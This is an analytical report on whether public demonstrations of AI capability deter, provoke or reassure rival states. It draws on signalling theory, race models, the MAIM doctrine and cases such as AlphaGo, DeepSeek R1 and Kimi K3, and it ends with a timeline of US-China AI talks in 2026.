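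Healey (2023), in *The Lingering Power of Cyber Brandishing*, replied that cyber capabilities lose their value gradually, because most targets are slow to repair a flaw even after they learn of it. Developers took two weeks to fix Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, but nearly a year later roughly a quarter or more of downloads of that software were still vulnerable versions. EternalBlue, a flaw in Microsoft Windows, caused enormous damage in 2017, and two years later attackers could still exploit it on more than a million machines. Healey also cites RAND research on 5.2 million attempted attacks, which found that 66% used flaws at least five years old and 37% used flaws at least ten years old.

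These figures show that an old flaw will usually work against somebody. But a state making a threat needs the flaw to work against something the rival's leaders care about, such as a power grid or a military network, and those leaders can order their best engineers to repair that first. Healey concedes that the best defenders would respond quickly to a narrow threat, but he thinks they would still need days or weeks, and that a weakness spread across thousands of organisations would last longer. Days or weeks could be long enough in a crisis that might be over in a fortnight, but not for a threat meant to last for years.

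Healey also shows that a cyber demonstration can be visible. A hacker could make a city's lights flicker at a time announced in advance. In the Sunburst campaign, Russian spies got into American government networks through software from SolarWinds. The United States discovered them in late 2020, and three months later would say only that it had "largely" removed them. Healey imagines that nobody had found the intrusion before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The spies could then have restarted every infected machine at once, just after a speech in which President Putin warned the United States to back down.

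That demonstration would have been close to an index, because only someone who controlled the machines could have restarted them on time. It would also have been an attack in itself, and it would have revealed which machines needed cleaning. Healey admits that it might have been counterproductive, because the United States and Europe went on to support Ukraine so strongly. Even a target that fully believed the demonstration could have decided to resist.

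An AI developer could show that it has access to someone else's network, for example by making the lights flicker. This could be as convincing as a nuclear test, but the victim would learn less about the AI. The flickering would prove that somebody got in, but not whether a model found the way in within an hour or a skilled team spent a year on it. A rival would want to know which when estimating how many more attacks to expect.

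States most often brandish cyber weapons through vague threats. President Biden warned Putin that the United States had significant cyber capability, adding, "He does not know exactly what it is". Such a threat keeps the details secret and relies on the sender's reputation. An American president could make the same sort of threat about AI, and the public performance of American models would make it more believable. Supporting a government's threat in this way is probably the most that a commercial showcase can do for deterrence.

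### Revealing a capability in a crisis

When a state reveals a capability may matter as much as what it reveals. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen and colleagues (2024) at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used a formal model to study when a state should reveal a secret weapon during a confrontation. In the model, an aggressor and a defender are each unsure exactly how strong or determined the other is. They found three situations in which revealing the weapon makes sense.

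| Reason to reveal | When it makes sense | What it is meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | One side is much stronger, but the other does not realise it | Correct the mistake without sending ships or troops |
| Reduce risk | The sides are about equal, but one is gambling | Make the gambler reconsider and allow time to negotiate |
| Compensate | Events elsewhere have made the state look weak | Stop rivals from lowering their estimate of its strength |

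In a dispute over Taiwan, Chinese leaders might take unusual risks because of economic decline or political trouble at home. The United States could respond by revealing a previously secret weapon, which might be less likely to start a fight than sending aircraft carriers. The American government would need to understand Chinese politics well enough to recognize that China's leaders were willing to take such risks. It would also need to ensure that the right people in Beijing noticed and understood the display.

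Long is more doubtful about revealing capabilities in a crisis. If the rival backs down without giving up anything permanent, it can repair the weaknesses it has just learned about and raise the dispute again in two years. The sender has then given up a secret in exchange for a delay. Jensen and colleagues also present the display as a way to gain time, so the two views are compatible and differ mainly on whether the delay is worth losing the secret. For AI the delay might be shorter than two years, because rivals have often needed only months to build something similar.

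AI capabilities are also weaker signals in a crisis because nobody can check them quickly. Even evaluators with the developer's help have often had three weeks or less to test a model. A rival government might have a few days and no access to the model. It would also have more reason than usual to suspect a bluff, since a state about to lose a confrontation gains most from bluffing. A missile test is easier to judge at short notice because radar can track the missile.

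Rivals have a further reason for suspicion, which is that a state may reveal capabilities to compensate for weakness. Jensen and colleagues expected Russia to show off more new weapons than the United States in the following years because its forces had performed badly in Ukraine. If weak states give more demonstrations than strong ones, holding one is slight evidence of weakness, and rivals should weigh that against what the demonstration shows.

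In all these works, the case that AI showcases deter rivals rests on theory and analogy, and none shows that an AI demonstration has ever deterred a state. Jensen and colleagues chose formal modelling partly because states conceal or exaggerate their strength, which leaves an uneven historical record. The crises over Taiwan and the South China Sea in their report are hypothetical. Green and Long's examples involve submarines, stealth aircraft and radio intercepts, and Healey's involve ordinary hacking.

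If an AI demonstration did deter a government, the case would be hard to recognise, because a deterred government doesn't act and seldom explains why. To document one, a historian would need evidence that the government had seriously considered an action, that its leaders saw the demonstration and believed it, and that they dropped the plan because of it rather than because of cost, bad weather or nuclear weapons. Such evidence usually comes from archives, which governments tend to open decades later.

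### When showing a lead invites attack

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a situation they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In it, rivals threaten the state that shows its strength, whereas so far that state has been the one making the threat.

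"Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, argues that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate all the others. Rivals would therefore watch its progress closely and sabotage the project if it seemed to be getting near, perhaps with a cyberattack at first and with missiles if that failed. A state that expects this has a reason not to try for dominance. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states threaten to strike before a rival finishes building a superintelligence, rather than to retaliate after an attack, as they do under mutual assured destruction.

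A demonstration that convinced everyone of a large lead would be dangerous in such a world, because it might persuade a rival to strike. Governments would want their projects to look less advanced than they were. But companies would still want to impress customers and investors, so a successful product launch could expose their own country to attack.

The main objection is that rivals cannot observe each other well enough. The guest essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that a state could miss a real bid for superintelligence and lose everything, or mistake something harmless for one. For instance, if China were stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, American officials might conclude that it was racing toward superintelligence and order an attack.

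The second mistake could happen easily, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state would lose 100 if a rival's bid succeeded, and would lose 20 to retaliation if it sabotaged the project, whether or not the bid was real. It should strike whenever it thinks the chance of a real bid is above 20%. Its initial estimate is 5%, but then it sees evidence that is five times as likely if the bid is real, such as a surprising demonstration or a rush of construction. Its estimate rises to 20.8%, so it strikes, even though it still thinks the project has an almost four in five chance of being harmless. A demonstration too weak to deter anyone could therefore provoke an attack as well as a race.

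The essay gives four reasons to expect poor evidence of rivals' AI progress. States can count chips and data centres but not better algorithms. Progress may also come too fast for spies to report it and leaders to respond. Spies would have to watch many laboratories at once, some with several sites. Spying may also make the rivalry worse, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its methods.

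DeepSeek's R1 is the essay's main example of a surprise. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had caught them unprepared. The example is weaker than it looks, because R1 only matched o1, and American officials could have read about one of its main training methods beforehand. But if intelligence agencies can overlook a company's published research, they may well miss its secret work too.

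Hendrycks and his co-authors were aware of some of these difficulties. They wanted states to learn to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones, so that nobody would attack a data centre that was only serving customers. They also suggested that AI could help verify what rivals were doing once development no longer needed such large sites. But according to the essay, these tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late. For now, satellites can find many of the large data centres but can't show what the computers inside are doing.

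MAIM also requires each state to believe that its rivals could carry out the sabotage. A hidden foothold in a foreign data centre is the kind of capability Green and Long had in mind, because proving that it exists would prompt the data centre's owner to look for it. Missiles avoid this problem because everyone knows the major powers have them, and nobody can quickly move a data centre out of range. But a missile strike on another nuclear power could start a war, so that power's leaders may doubt that anyone would order one. Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed building data centres in remote areas, where an attack would kill fewer civilians. That might make such an order a little easier to believe.

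## Do AI showcases provoke rivals?

A government that would never bomb a foreign data centre may still respond to a demonstration by spending more on its own AI. It needs less evidence to increase spending than to give up something it wants, because preparing for an imaginary threat usually does much less harm than being unprepared for a real one.

Suppose preparing costs a government 10, and being unprepared against a real capability would cost it 100. If preparing would prevent the whole loss, it pays whenever

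$$100p > 10$$

where *p* is the probability that the capability is real. The threshold is therefore 10%. If preparing would prevent only half of the loss, the threshold rises to 20%.

A government that starts at 5% will reach the 10% threshold after a demonstration with a likelihood ratio of just over 2, but deterring it takes a much higher ratio. In the earlier example, where a rival stood to gain 6 or lose 10, the rival would hold back only above 60%, even if a capable sender were certain to punish it. Getting from 5% to 60% takes a likelihood ratio of 28.5, so any demonstration with a ratio between about 2 and 28 would provoke this government without deterring it.

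A government that started at 15% would already be preparing, and would continue after the demonstration. Someone who noticed only that the spending came after the demonstration might think the demonstration caused it. To tell whether a demonstration provoked a rival, we need to know what the rival would have done without it.

A demonstration also makes no difference if racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents this view as a prisoner's dilemma in order to argue against it. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is therefore better whether the other side races (2 rather than 0) or holds back (4 rather than 3). But if racing alone were worth only 2.5, each side would do better to hold back as long as it put the chance of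 the other racing below 20%. A demonstration that raised this estimate above 20% could then start a race.

### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

China's State Council, its cabinet, published a national plan for AI in July 2017, 16 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and about two months after the program beat Ke Jie in China. One of the plan's aims was to build "China's first-mover advantage", according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

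*Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that two professors who advised on the plan called AlphaGo's success a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. They said it made officials immediately reconsider China's AI strategy. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* also cites two professors, whom the New York Times had interviewed without naming them. They are probably the same two people, in which case both accounts rest on the same testimony. That testimony is still good evidence, because the professors were in a position to know. The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) more cautiously concludes that AlphaGo seems to have "catalyzed in part" the decision to write the plan.

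China had begun planning for AI before either match, however.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | "Internet Plus" guidelines name AI as one of 11 areas for action |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | The government issues a three-year AI plan |
| July 2016 | It announces 15 large science projects, without one for AI |
| February 2017 | It adds "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" as a sixteenth |
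| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council completes and publishes its AI plan |

The list of 11 areas comes from USITO's *State Council Provides Guidance on the "Internet Plus" Action Plan*. The three-year plan appeared only two months after Lee's defeat, but its stated purpose was to carry out the 2015 guidelines, according to the opening lines of CSET's translation of the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. Ke Jie's loss came about six weeks before officials finished the 2017 plan, probably too late to change much of it.

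The list of science projects fits poorly with an immediate reaction. Four months after AlphaGo beat Lee, the Chinese government still had no large project devoted to AI, and it added one seven months later. In between, the Obama administration published its own AI plans, which The Diplomat mentions as background. Ding also finds evidence that Chinese officials use American strategy as a reference point. The timing fits a response to American policy documents at least as well as a response to a Go match, though large bureaucracies can take a year to react.

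AlphaGo probably made an existing policy bigger and more urgent. Without it, China would very likely still have had a national AI plan, though perhaps a smaller or later one. Ding thinks the main motive was economic. Local governments were already acting before the national plan came out. The city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion fund for AI companies a month earlier.

Officials who took a Go match as a warning about Western AI research in general drew a weak inference, but that may be enough when the threshold is 10%.

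### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and investors showed little alarm at first. A week later, when DeepSeek's chatbot had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, erasing nearly $600 billion of its market value. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry.

Investors seem to have reacted more to the attention than to new information, since DeepSeek had published the low training cost of its earlier V3 model in December. They feared that developers would need fewer chips than expected, so they were not betting on an arms race, which would have increased demand. Nvidia's shares rose almost 9% the next day.

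American policy changed less than the headlines suggested.

| Policy | Before the market fell | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Racing China | In 2024 a commission advising Congress proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI | In July 2025 the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan |
| Chip exports | Limits since 2022, and a stricter worldwide rule issued a week before R1 | Officials restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April, dropped the worldwide rule in May and agreed to allow H20 sales again in July |
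| Regulation | Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order on the day R1 came out | The July plan called for fewer rules |
| Data centres | OpenAI and its partners announced the $500 billion Stargate project the day after R1 came out | The largest technology companies kept or raised their spending plans |

An announcement that closely follows a showcase may not be a response to it. OpenAI announced Stargate one day after R1, but a $500 billion project would have been planned well before then. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite both the commission's proposal and the July plan as calls for a race, but the proposal came before R1, so R1 could not have prompted it.

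The April restriction on the H20 is a better candidate for provocation, because R1 had convinced some members of Congress that export limits were too loose. But other people took R1 as proof that the limits had failed, and the administration reversed the restriction three months later. The clearest direct responses were narrow. Within two weeks of R1's release, the US Navy, NASA and Texas had restricted the use of DeepSeek, mainly over security and privacy. They were reacting to a Chinese company handling American data, and the restrictions would have made sense even if R1 had been mediocre.

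### Kimi K3

Commentators reacted to Kimi K3 in July 2026 much as they had to R1. Axios said that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone" and quoted the analyst Kim Isenberg, who expected the model to "trigger some code red for some". Axios also noted that Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which threatened the prices American companies could charge and their case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. If investors had acted on that fear, Kimi K3 would have slowed American developers.

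According to Axios, the Trump administration faced awkward choices. Stricter safety rules might slow American companies just as China sped up, while looser rules would make the release of a dangerous model more likely. Restricting Chinese models would protect American companies at home but leave foreign customers to Chinese competitors.

American officials responded partly by testing Kimi K3's hacking skills with AISI. Its results were weak, so the officials had less reason for alarm about hacking than the commentators who read its rankings. The model may also have added urgency to the distillation accusations that American agencies made in September, but Anthropic had already accused Moonshot in February, five months before the model came out.

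None of this establishes that Kimi K3 changed American policy. New American models are also weak evidence of a reaction to it, because Axios reported at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

### Models of a race

It is hard to learn from these cases what a rival would have done if it had known less. In a mathematical model, researchers can change what each side knows and keep everything else the same.

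Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is

$$c - s$$

and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

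Consider two teams with an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2. If each team knows only its own capability, it does best to set its safety level at half that capability. A team with a capability of 1.5 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.75. If its rival has a capability of 1.2, the first team wins, and the risk of disaster is 25%.

Now suppose both teams give perfectly convincing demonstrations. The weaker team sees that it is close behind and could win by neglecting safety. To stay ahead, the stronger team has to cut its safety to 0.3, the size of the gap between them. This gives it a score of 1.2, which the weaker team could match only by abandoning safety altogether. The risk of disaster rises from 25% to 70%.

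If the weaker team's capability had been only 0.3, the demonstrations would have helped. The stronger team would have seen that it could take every precaution and still win, and the risk would have fallen from 25% to zero. The overall effect of information depends on how often the teams turn out to be close. The paper's formulas give these average risks for two teams:

| Range of capability (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
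|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is always safest, because a team that doesn't know where it stands has little reason to take risks. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, sharing information is safer than each team keeping its own secret. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams may need to agree on precautions.

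In this model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have scores *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub>, the first wins with probability

$$P(1 \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}$$

In this formula, *e* is the constant of about 2.718, and *m* is how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.3 gives a state a 57% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 95% chance when *m* is 10.

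When luck matters a lot, cutting safety gives little advantage. Two states that know they are close then have much less reason to cut it, while a state that only suspects it is behind keeps taking risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive. In their main illustration, with high enmity, private knowledge becomes safer when *m* is about 6. They expect races to be less decisive early, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive near the end.

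Besides revealing the sender's strength, a showcase may therefore persuade people that a method works and that progress will be fast. They may then see the race as more decisive and take more risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly think that unfounded hype can increase the danger.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples are suggestive but don't test their model very well. They treat the missile race of the late 1950s as a race with private information. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping that the United States would see that it was far behind and give way. American officials could not check the claim, feared that it was true and built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They treat the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 as part of a race with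 public information. The United States learned from the launch that it was close behind, and it launched its own satellite four months later.

But the space race and the arms race involved the same two countries in the same years, and a version of the first Soviet intercontinental missile carried Sputnik into orbit. American officials were responding to the satellite and the missile claims together, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. The United States also had a satellite programme before Sputnik, much as China had AI plans before AlphaGo.

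South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 and did not test any of them. Its neighbours did not start an arms race because they did not know about the weapons.

These models compare secrecy with perfect knowledge, but AI demonstrations usually give rivals only a rough and biased idea of the sender's capability. A vague impression that the other side is close could have the worst effects of both secrecy and perfect knowledge. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, gives some grounds for hope. In it, when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

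Secrecy can also encourage racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers a case where AI companies can agree to slow down but see each other's internal progress only after a delay. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a company can build before rivals react, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement.

People do not always behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The more often players chose Unsafe, the higher their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no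 difference.

The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that if a player was level in the race and had just played Safe, seeing the opponent play Unsafe raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 80%. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead took fewer risks, but this result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The players were also not governments, and they knew their opponents' exact positions. Still, the experiment suggests that a rival may react more to signs that the other side is cutting corners than to its exact lead. A company that boasts about how quickly it released a model might provoke its competitors more than one that publishes a high score.

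### Provoking a rival on purpose

A state may want its rival to react. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020) argues that the United States should sometimes reveal a military capability to provoke a response that is "costly and unproductive". It could show an abandoned project so that the rival pursues a technological dead end, or hint at a weapon that does not exist. Mahnken's shorter *Selective Disclosure* (2021) gives the example of American bombers in the Cold War, which exploited the Soviet military's existing emphasis on air defence.

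The threshold example suggests why this could work with AI. A misleading video might cost almost nothing to make, yet the rival would spend 10 if the video raised its estimate from 5% to 10%. Mahnken recommends hinting at breakthroughs in poorly understood fields, and names autonomous systems as one area where disclosing real progress might impose costs.

Provoking a rival into wasting money on AI is hard because the rival can usually find another use for what it buys. If it spends 10 on radars that are useful only against one type of bomber, it loses nearly all of that money when the bomber proves harmless. If it spends 10 on data centres and earns back 8 by selling services to companies, it loses only 2, and if it earns back 12, the sender has made it richer. Khrushchev had a worse version of this problem. His bluff certainly made the United States spend money, but by 1965 that money had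 bought more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. If AlphaGo did help to provoke China's AI plan, it encouraged spending that China wanted for economic reasons anyway.

Mahnken's criteria provide reasons both to reveal and to conceal AI capabilities. Like Green and Long, he would protect capabilities that a rival can counter quickly, which is a reason not to show off a model that others can match in a few months. But he is more willing to reveal a capability if the sender can soon take the next step, as a leading developer with a better model in training can. He also stresses that the sender must understand the rival's bureaucracy well enough to predict its response, and he thinks the United States knows China and Russia less well than it once knew the Soviet Union.

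Trying to make a rival waste money might still work if the rival spent it on something very specialised, such as defences against one imaginary AI weapon. Sending its researchers after a false idea would probably achieve less, because they can often test an idea on a small model before spending much on it. DeepSeek, for example, guessed wrong twice about o1's method but still matched o1 within months. Announcing a false breakthrough would also mislead the sender's own investors, allies and researchers, who might waste more money on it than the rival did.

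## Can an AI showcase reassure a rival?

A state may want to reassure a rival it has alarmed, but demonstrating what its AI can do is poor evidence that it won't use that AI against anyone. Suppose a developer demonstrates a model that refuses every request for help with a cyberattack. The developer may still have a stronger model, or a copy of the same one retrained to stop refusing. An aggressive state with a secret model could give the same demonstration, so seeing it should barely change the rival's estimate of whether the owner has something worse.

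### Three inspections or seven

A state can prove that it has a capability with one example, but to prove that it lacks one, it has to rule out every place where the capability might be hidden. Nuclear negotiators had the same difficulty in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the places where the ground had shaken. Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the Americans wanted seven.

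According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspectors.

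Experts could not have settled the matter, because they had no way to calculate how much doubt was small enough for either government. Suppose there were 50 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors choosing at random would find it 6% of the time with three visits and 14% with seven. They would do better by visiting the most suspicious sites first, but some doubt would remain.

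Daley expects the same argument over AI. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computing. They would have to decide how large a hidden run the monitors must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon. A government that feared spying would limit what the monitors could see, which would leave more doubt. Domestic opponents of the agreement would use that doubt to demand more access, which would increase the fear of spying again. Better software would not necessarily help, because a program that can detect a forbidden training run may also reveal, from the same data, how fast a laboratory runs its experiments.

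Daley proposes that monitoring systems reveal as little as possible beyond whether a state has complied, and that the two sides test them together before their positions harden. Scientists did something similar for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. "We will not prove the negative", he writes, and he would settle for detecting serious cheating early enough to respond. Even this depends on neither side expecting a small lead to become permanent, since a side that was ahead and expected to stay there would have little reason to warn anyone.

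### Four ways to make a promise costly

A rival that cannot rule out a hidden capability may still believe a promise not to use it if the promise exposes the sender to some loss. Quek sorted such costly signals into four types, based on when the sender bears the loss and whether the loss depends on what the sender does later. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner at CSET found AI examples of all four.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | AI example |
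|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Promising publicly to test its models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building test facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Accounting for the chips in its data centres year after year |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender can recover some of the cost | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

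Real signals often mix these types. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year for a base in Europe. A bomb shelter has a reducible cost, because the government that paid for it recovers some of the value if war comes and the shelter saves lives. Signals with reducible costs were the ones that worked in Quek's experiments even when the cost was low.

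Signals can also have harmful effects the sender did not intend. CSET warns that American statements about democratic AI could strain relations with partners who do not share those values, and could expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

The base and the shelter both make a threat more believable. To reassure a rival, a state has to show that it will *not* act, and some of the mechanisms work much less well for that.

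### Can an aggressive state pass for a restrained one?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They are unsure that AI could ever make trampling possible, but a rival that feared being trampled might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

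They treat the problem as a signalling game. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only its own government knows which. The United States chooses whether to send a signal, then the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the United States gets the AI and decides whether to trample the rival.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that being attacked is worth 0 to the United States and using the AI peacefully is worth 10. Trampling is worth 30 to an aggressive United States and less than 10 to a restrained one.

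The rival learns nothing from a sunk cost here. A restrained United States would bear a cost of up to 10 to avoid the attack, while an aggressive one would bear up to 30 because it has more to gain. The aggressive state would therefore accept any cost that the restrained one would. This is the reverse of Spence's labour market, because the more dangerous sender has the stronger reason to send the signal. Installment costs fail in the same way, since the United States bears them whether or not it tramples.

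Tying hands can work if the penalty is large enough. If breaking a public promise reduced its payoff by 5 through lost reputation, an aggressive United States would make the promise, wait for the AI and then break it, ending up with 25 instead of 10. If the loss were more than 20, even an aggressive United States would do better to keep its word. The rival could then rely on the promise without knowing which type of United States it faced.

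Patell and Guest doubt that reputation is worth so much. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if their country seems to gain from it, and other countries can do little to a state that has outgrown them. They think reducible costs are more promising. The United States could place assets in escrow that it would lose if it trampled. With 25 in escrow, an aggressive state would be left with 5 if it trampled and 10 if it did not, while a restrained state would get everything back. They concede that this use of escrow is largely untried.

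Two problems affect all of these signals. Powerful AI could raise the stakes so much that a penalty fixed today becomes trivial. If trampling were worth 500 instead of 30, the escrow would have to exceed 490. The government could also change, or the same leaders could become more ambitious once they had the power. Suppose a rival is 95% sure that the present American government is restrained, and thinks each of the next three has a 10% chance of being aggressive. It should then put the chance that all four are restrained at only 69%.

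A state could avoid both problems by making trampling impossible, for example by building only AI systems that lack the necessary abilities or refuse to use them. Patell and Guest suggest that American developers could start by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI to behave. This would be a modest signal rather than a guarantee, because a developer can rewrite the document and nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably. The rival would also have to check that every known system was safe and that no unknown ones existed. And a model that refused to design weapons might still help with research that led to them, or help build a successor without the same limits.

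These obstacles matter most if the rival is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power and wants to abuse it. Patell and Guest admit that their measures would probably not reassure such a rival fully. But real governments are likely to have doubts, and the danger they see is roughly

$$p_{\text{trampled}} = p_{\text{possible}} \times p_{\text{on track}} \times p_{\text{would}}$$

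These are the probabilities that AI can give a state such power, that the United States is on track to get it, and that it would then trample its rivals. In the earlier sabotage example, a state attacked if it estimated the danger at more than 20%. Multiplying estimates of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 gives a danger of 21%, so the state attacks. If several modest signals together reduce the last estimate to 0.4, the danger falls to about 17% and the state holds back.

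A showcase pushes in the other direction. If it convinces the rival that the technology works and that the United States is close, the first two estimates might rise to 0.9 each. The last estimate would then have to fall below 0.25 to prevent an attack. A private company's showcase can have this effect even if the government had no part in it. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the abilities behind AlphaGo as an extension of American state power.

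Some Americans might object to making concessions to adversaries. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would be reducing its own risk of war, and that it sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability instead of victory. They claim only that restraint deserves comparison with the other available policies, not that it is the best of them.

### Evidence that a project is harmless

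In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage makes a broader argument that applies to companies as well as states. If developers cannot show that they are taking precautions, their competitors will assume the worst and cut corners to keep up. Outsiders would need to be confident that a developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, will not let others steal its technology and cause one, and has truthfully described the technology's risks and uses. They would also need to know that the developer is not planning harm, and that they would get timely warning if this changed. Asking for a warning is more realistic than asking for a promise that binds every future government.

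A developer's own test results cannot provide all of this. Brundage cites Volkswagen's emissions cheating to show that even claims about cars are hard to verify. He would combine evidence from several sources, including tracking of large collections of chips, neutral auditors and trial inspections. His most unusual proposal is a worldwide system to reward insiders who expose false claims, for example when a military hides a data centre or a company gives auditors the wrong model.

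This could make silence informative. Suppose a secret project employs 200 people, each with a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, there is only a 13% chance that nobody reports it. A year of silence would then favour the absence of a project by a likelihood ratio of about 7.5. But if fear of prison reduced each person's chance to 0.01%, a secret project would go unreported 98% of the time, and silence would be almost no evidence of its absence. Rewards would therefore reassure China about the United States more than the reverse. Brundage warns that rewards could also encourage false reports, expose valuable secrets and put informers in danger.

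He also accepts that some militaries won't want to look harmless. They may prefer to deter their rivals by frightening them, or refuse to limit their freedom of action as a convincing signal would require.

### A danger both sides can see

A showcase that reveals nothing about its owner's intentions might still ease a rivalry if it convinces both governments that they face the same danger. Criminals with a powerful hacking model could attack either country, and the two governments could want warning of such attacks without trusting each other very much. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* suggested in May 2026 that Mythos Preview might be having this effect.

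It gave three reasons why American officials might want China to adopt similar controls. If only American companies had to wait for safety reviews, Chinese companies would catch up faster. If only the United States restricted access to its most dangerous models, terrorists could get equivalent ones from China. The two governments might also want to rule out certain military uses, such as attacks on civilian infrastructure.

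The second reason becomes stronger as Chinese developers catch up. A leader with a four-year lead can keep a dangerous capability away from terrorists by itself for that long, but if the lead shrinks to four months, it will soon need its rival's help. Fast copying therefore gives the two sides more reason to talk, even though it weakens a showcase as a threat.

The United States and China may not see the same danger. The Chinese scholar Li Yan sees the Mythos programme as an exclusive American club. Geopolitechs, whose author has joined unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts, reports that the Americans worried mainly about catastrophes and loss of control over AI, while the Chinese side was more concerned with chip restrictions, copyright and rules for content. Some Chinese observers also believe that the United States seeks negotiations when its lead is small and relies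 on pressure when its lead is large. They may see an invitation to talk about safety after an American showcase as an attempt to hold China back, and a joint test of Chinese models as spying.

### American and Chinese talks in 2026

American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans raised misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. Geopolitechs reports that many on the American side were dissatisfied, partly because China had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. President Trump's administration then showed little interest in continuing the talks.

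| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| 24 April | A US Treasury official says that AI will be on the agenda when Trump and Xi meet |
| May | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing |
| September | Officials discuss AI during trade talks, and the two leaders agree to a regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| 10 November | Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, describes the plans for the dialogue |
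| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
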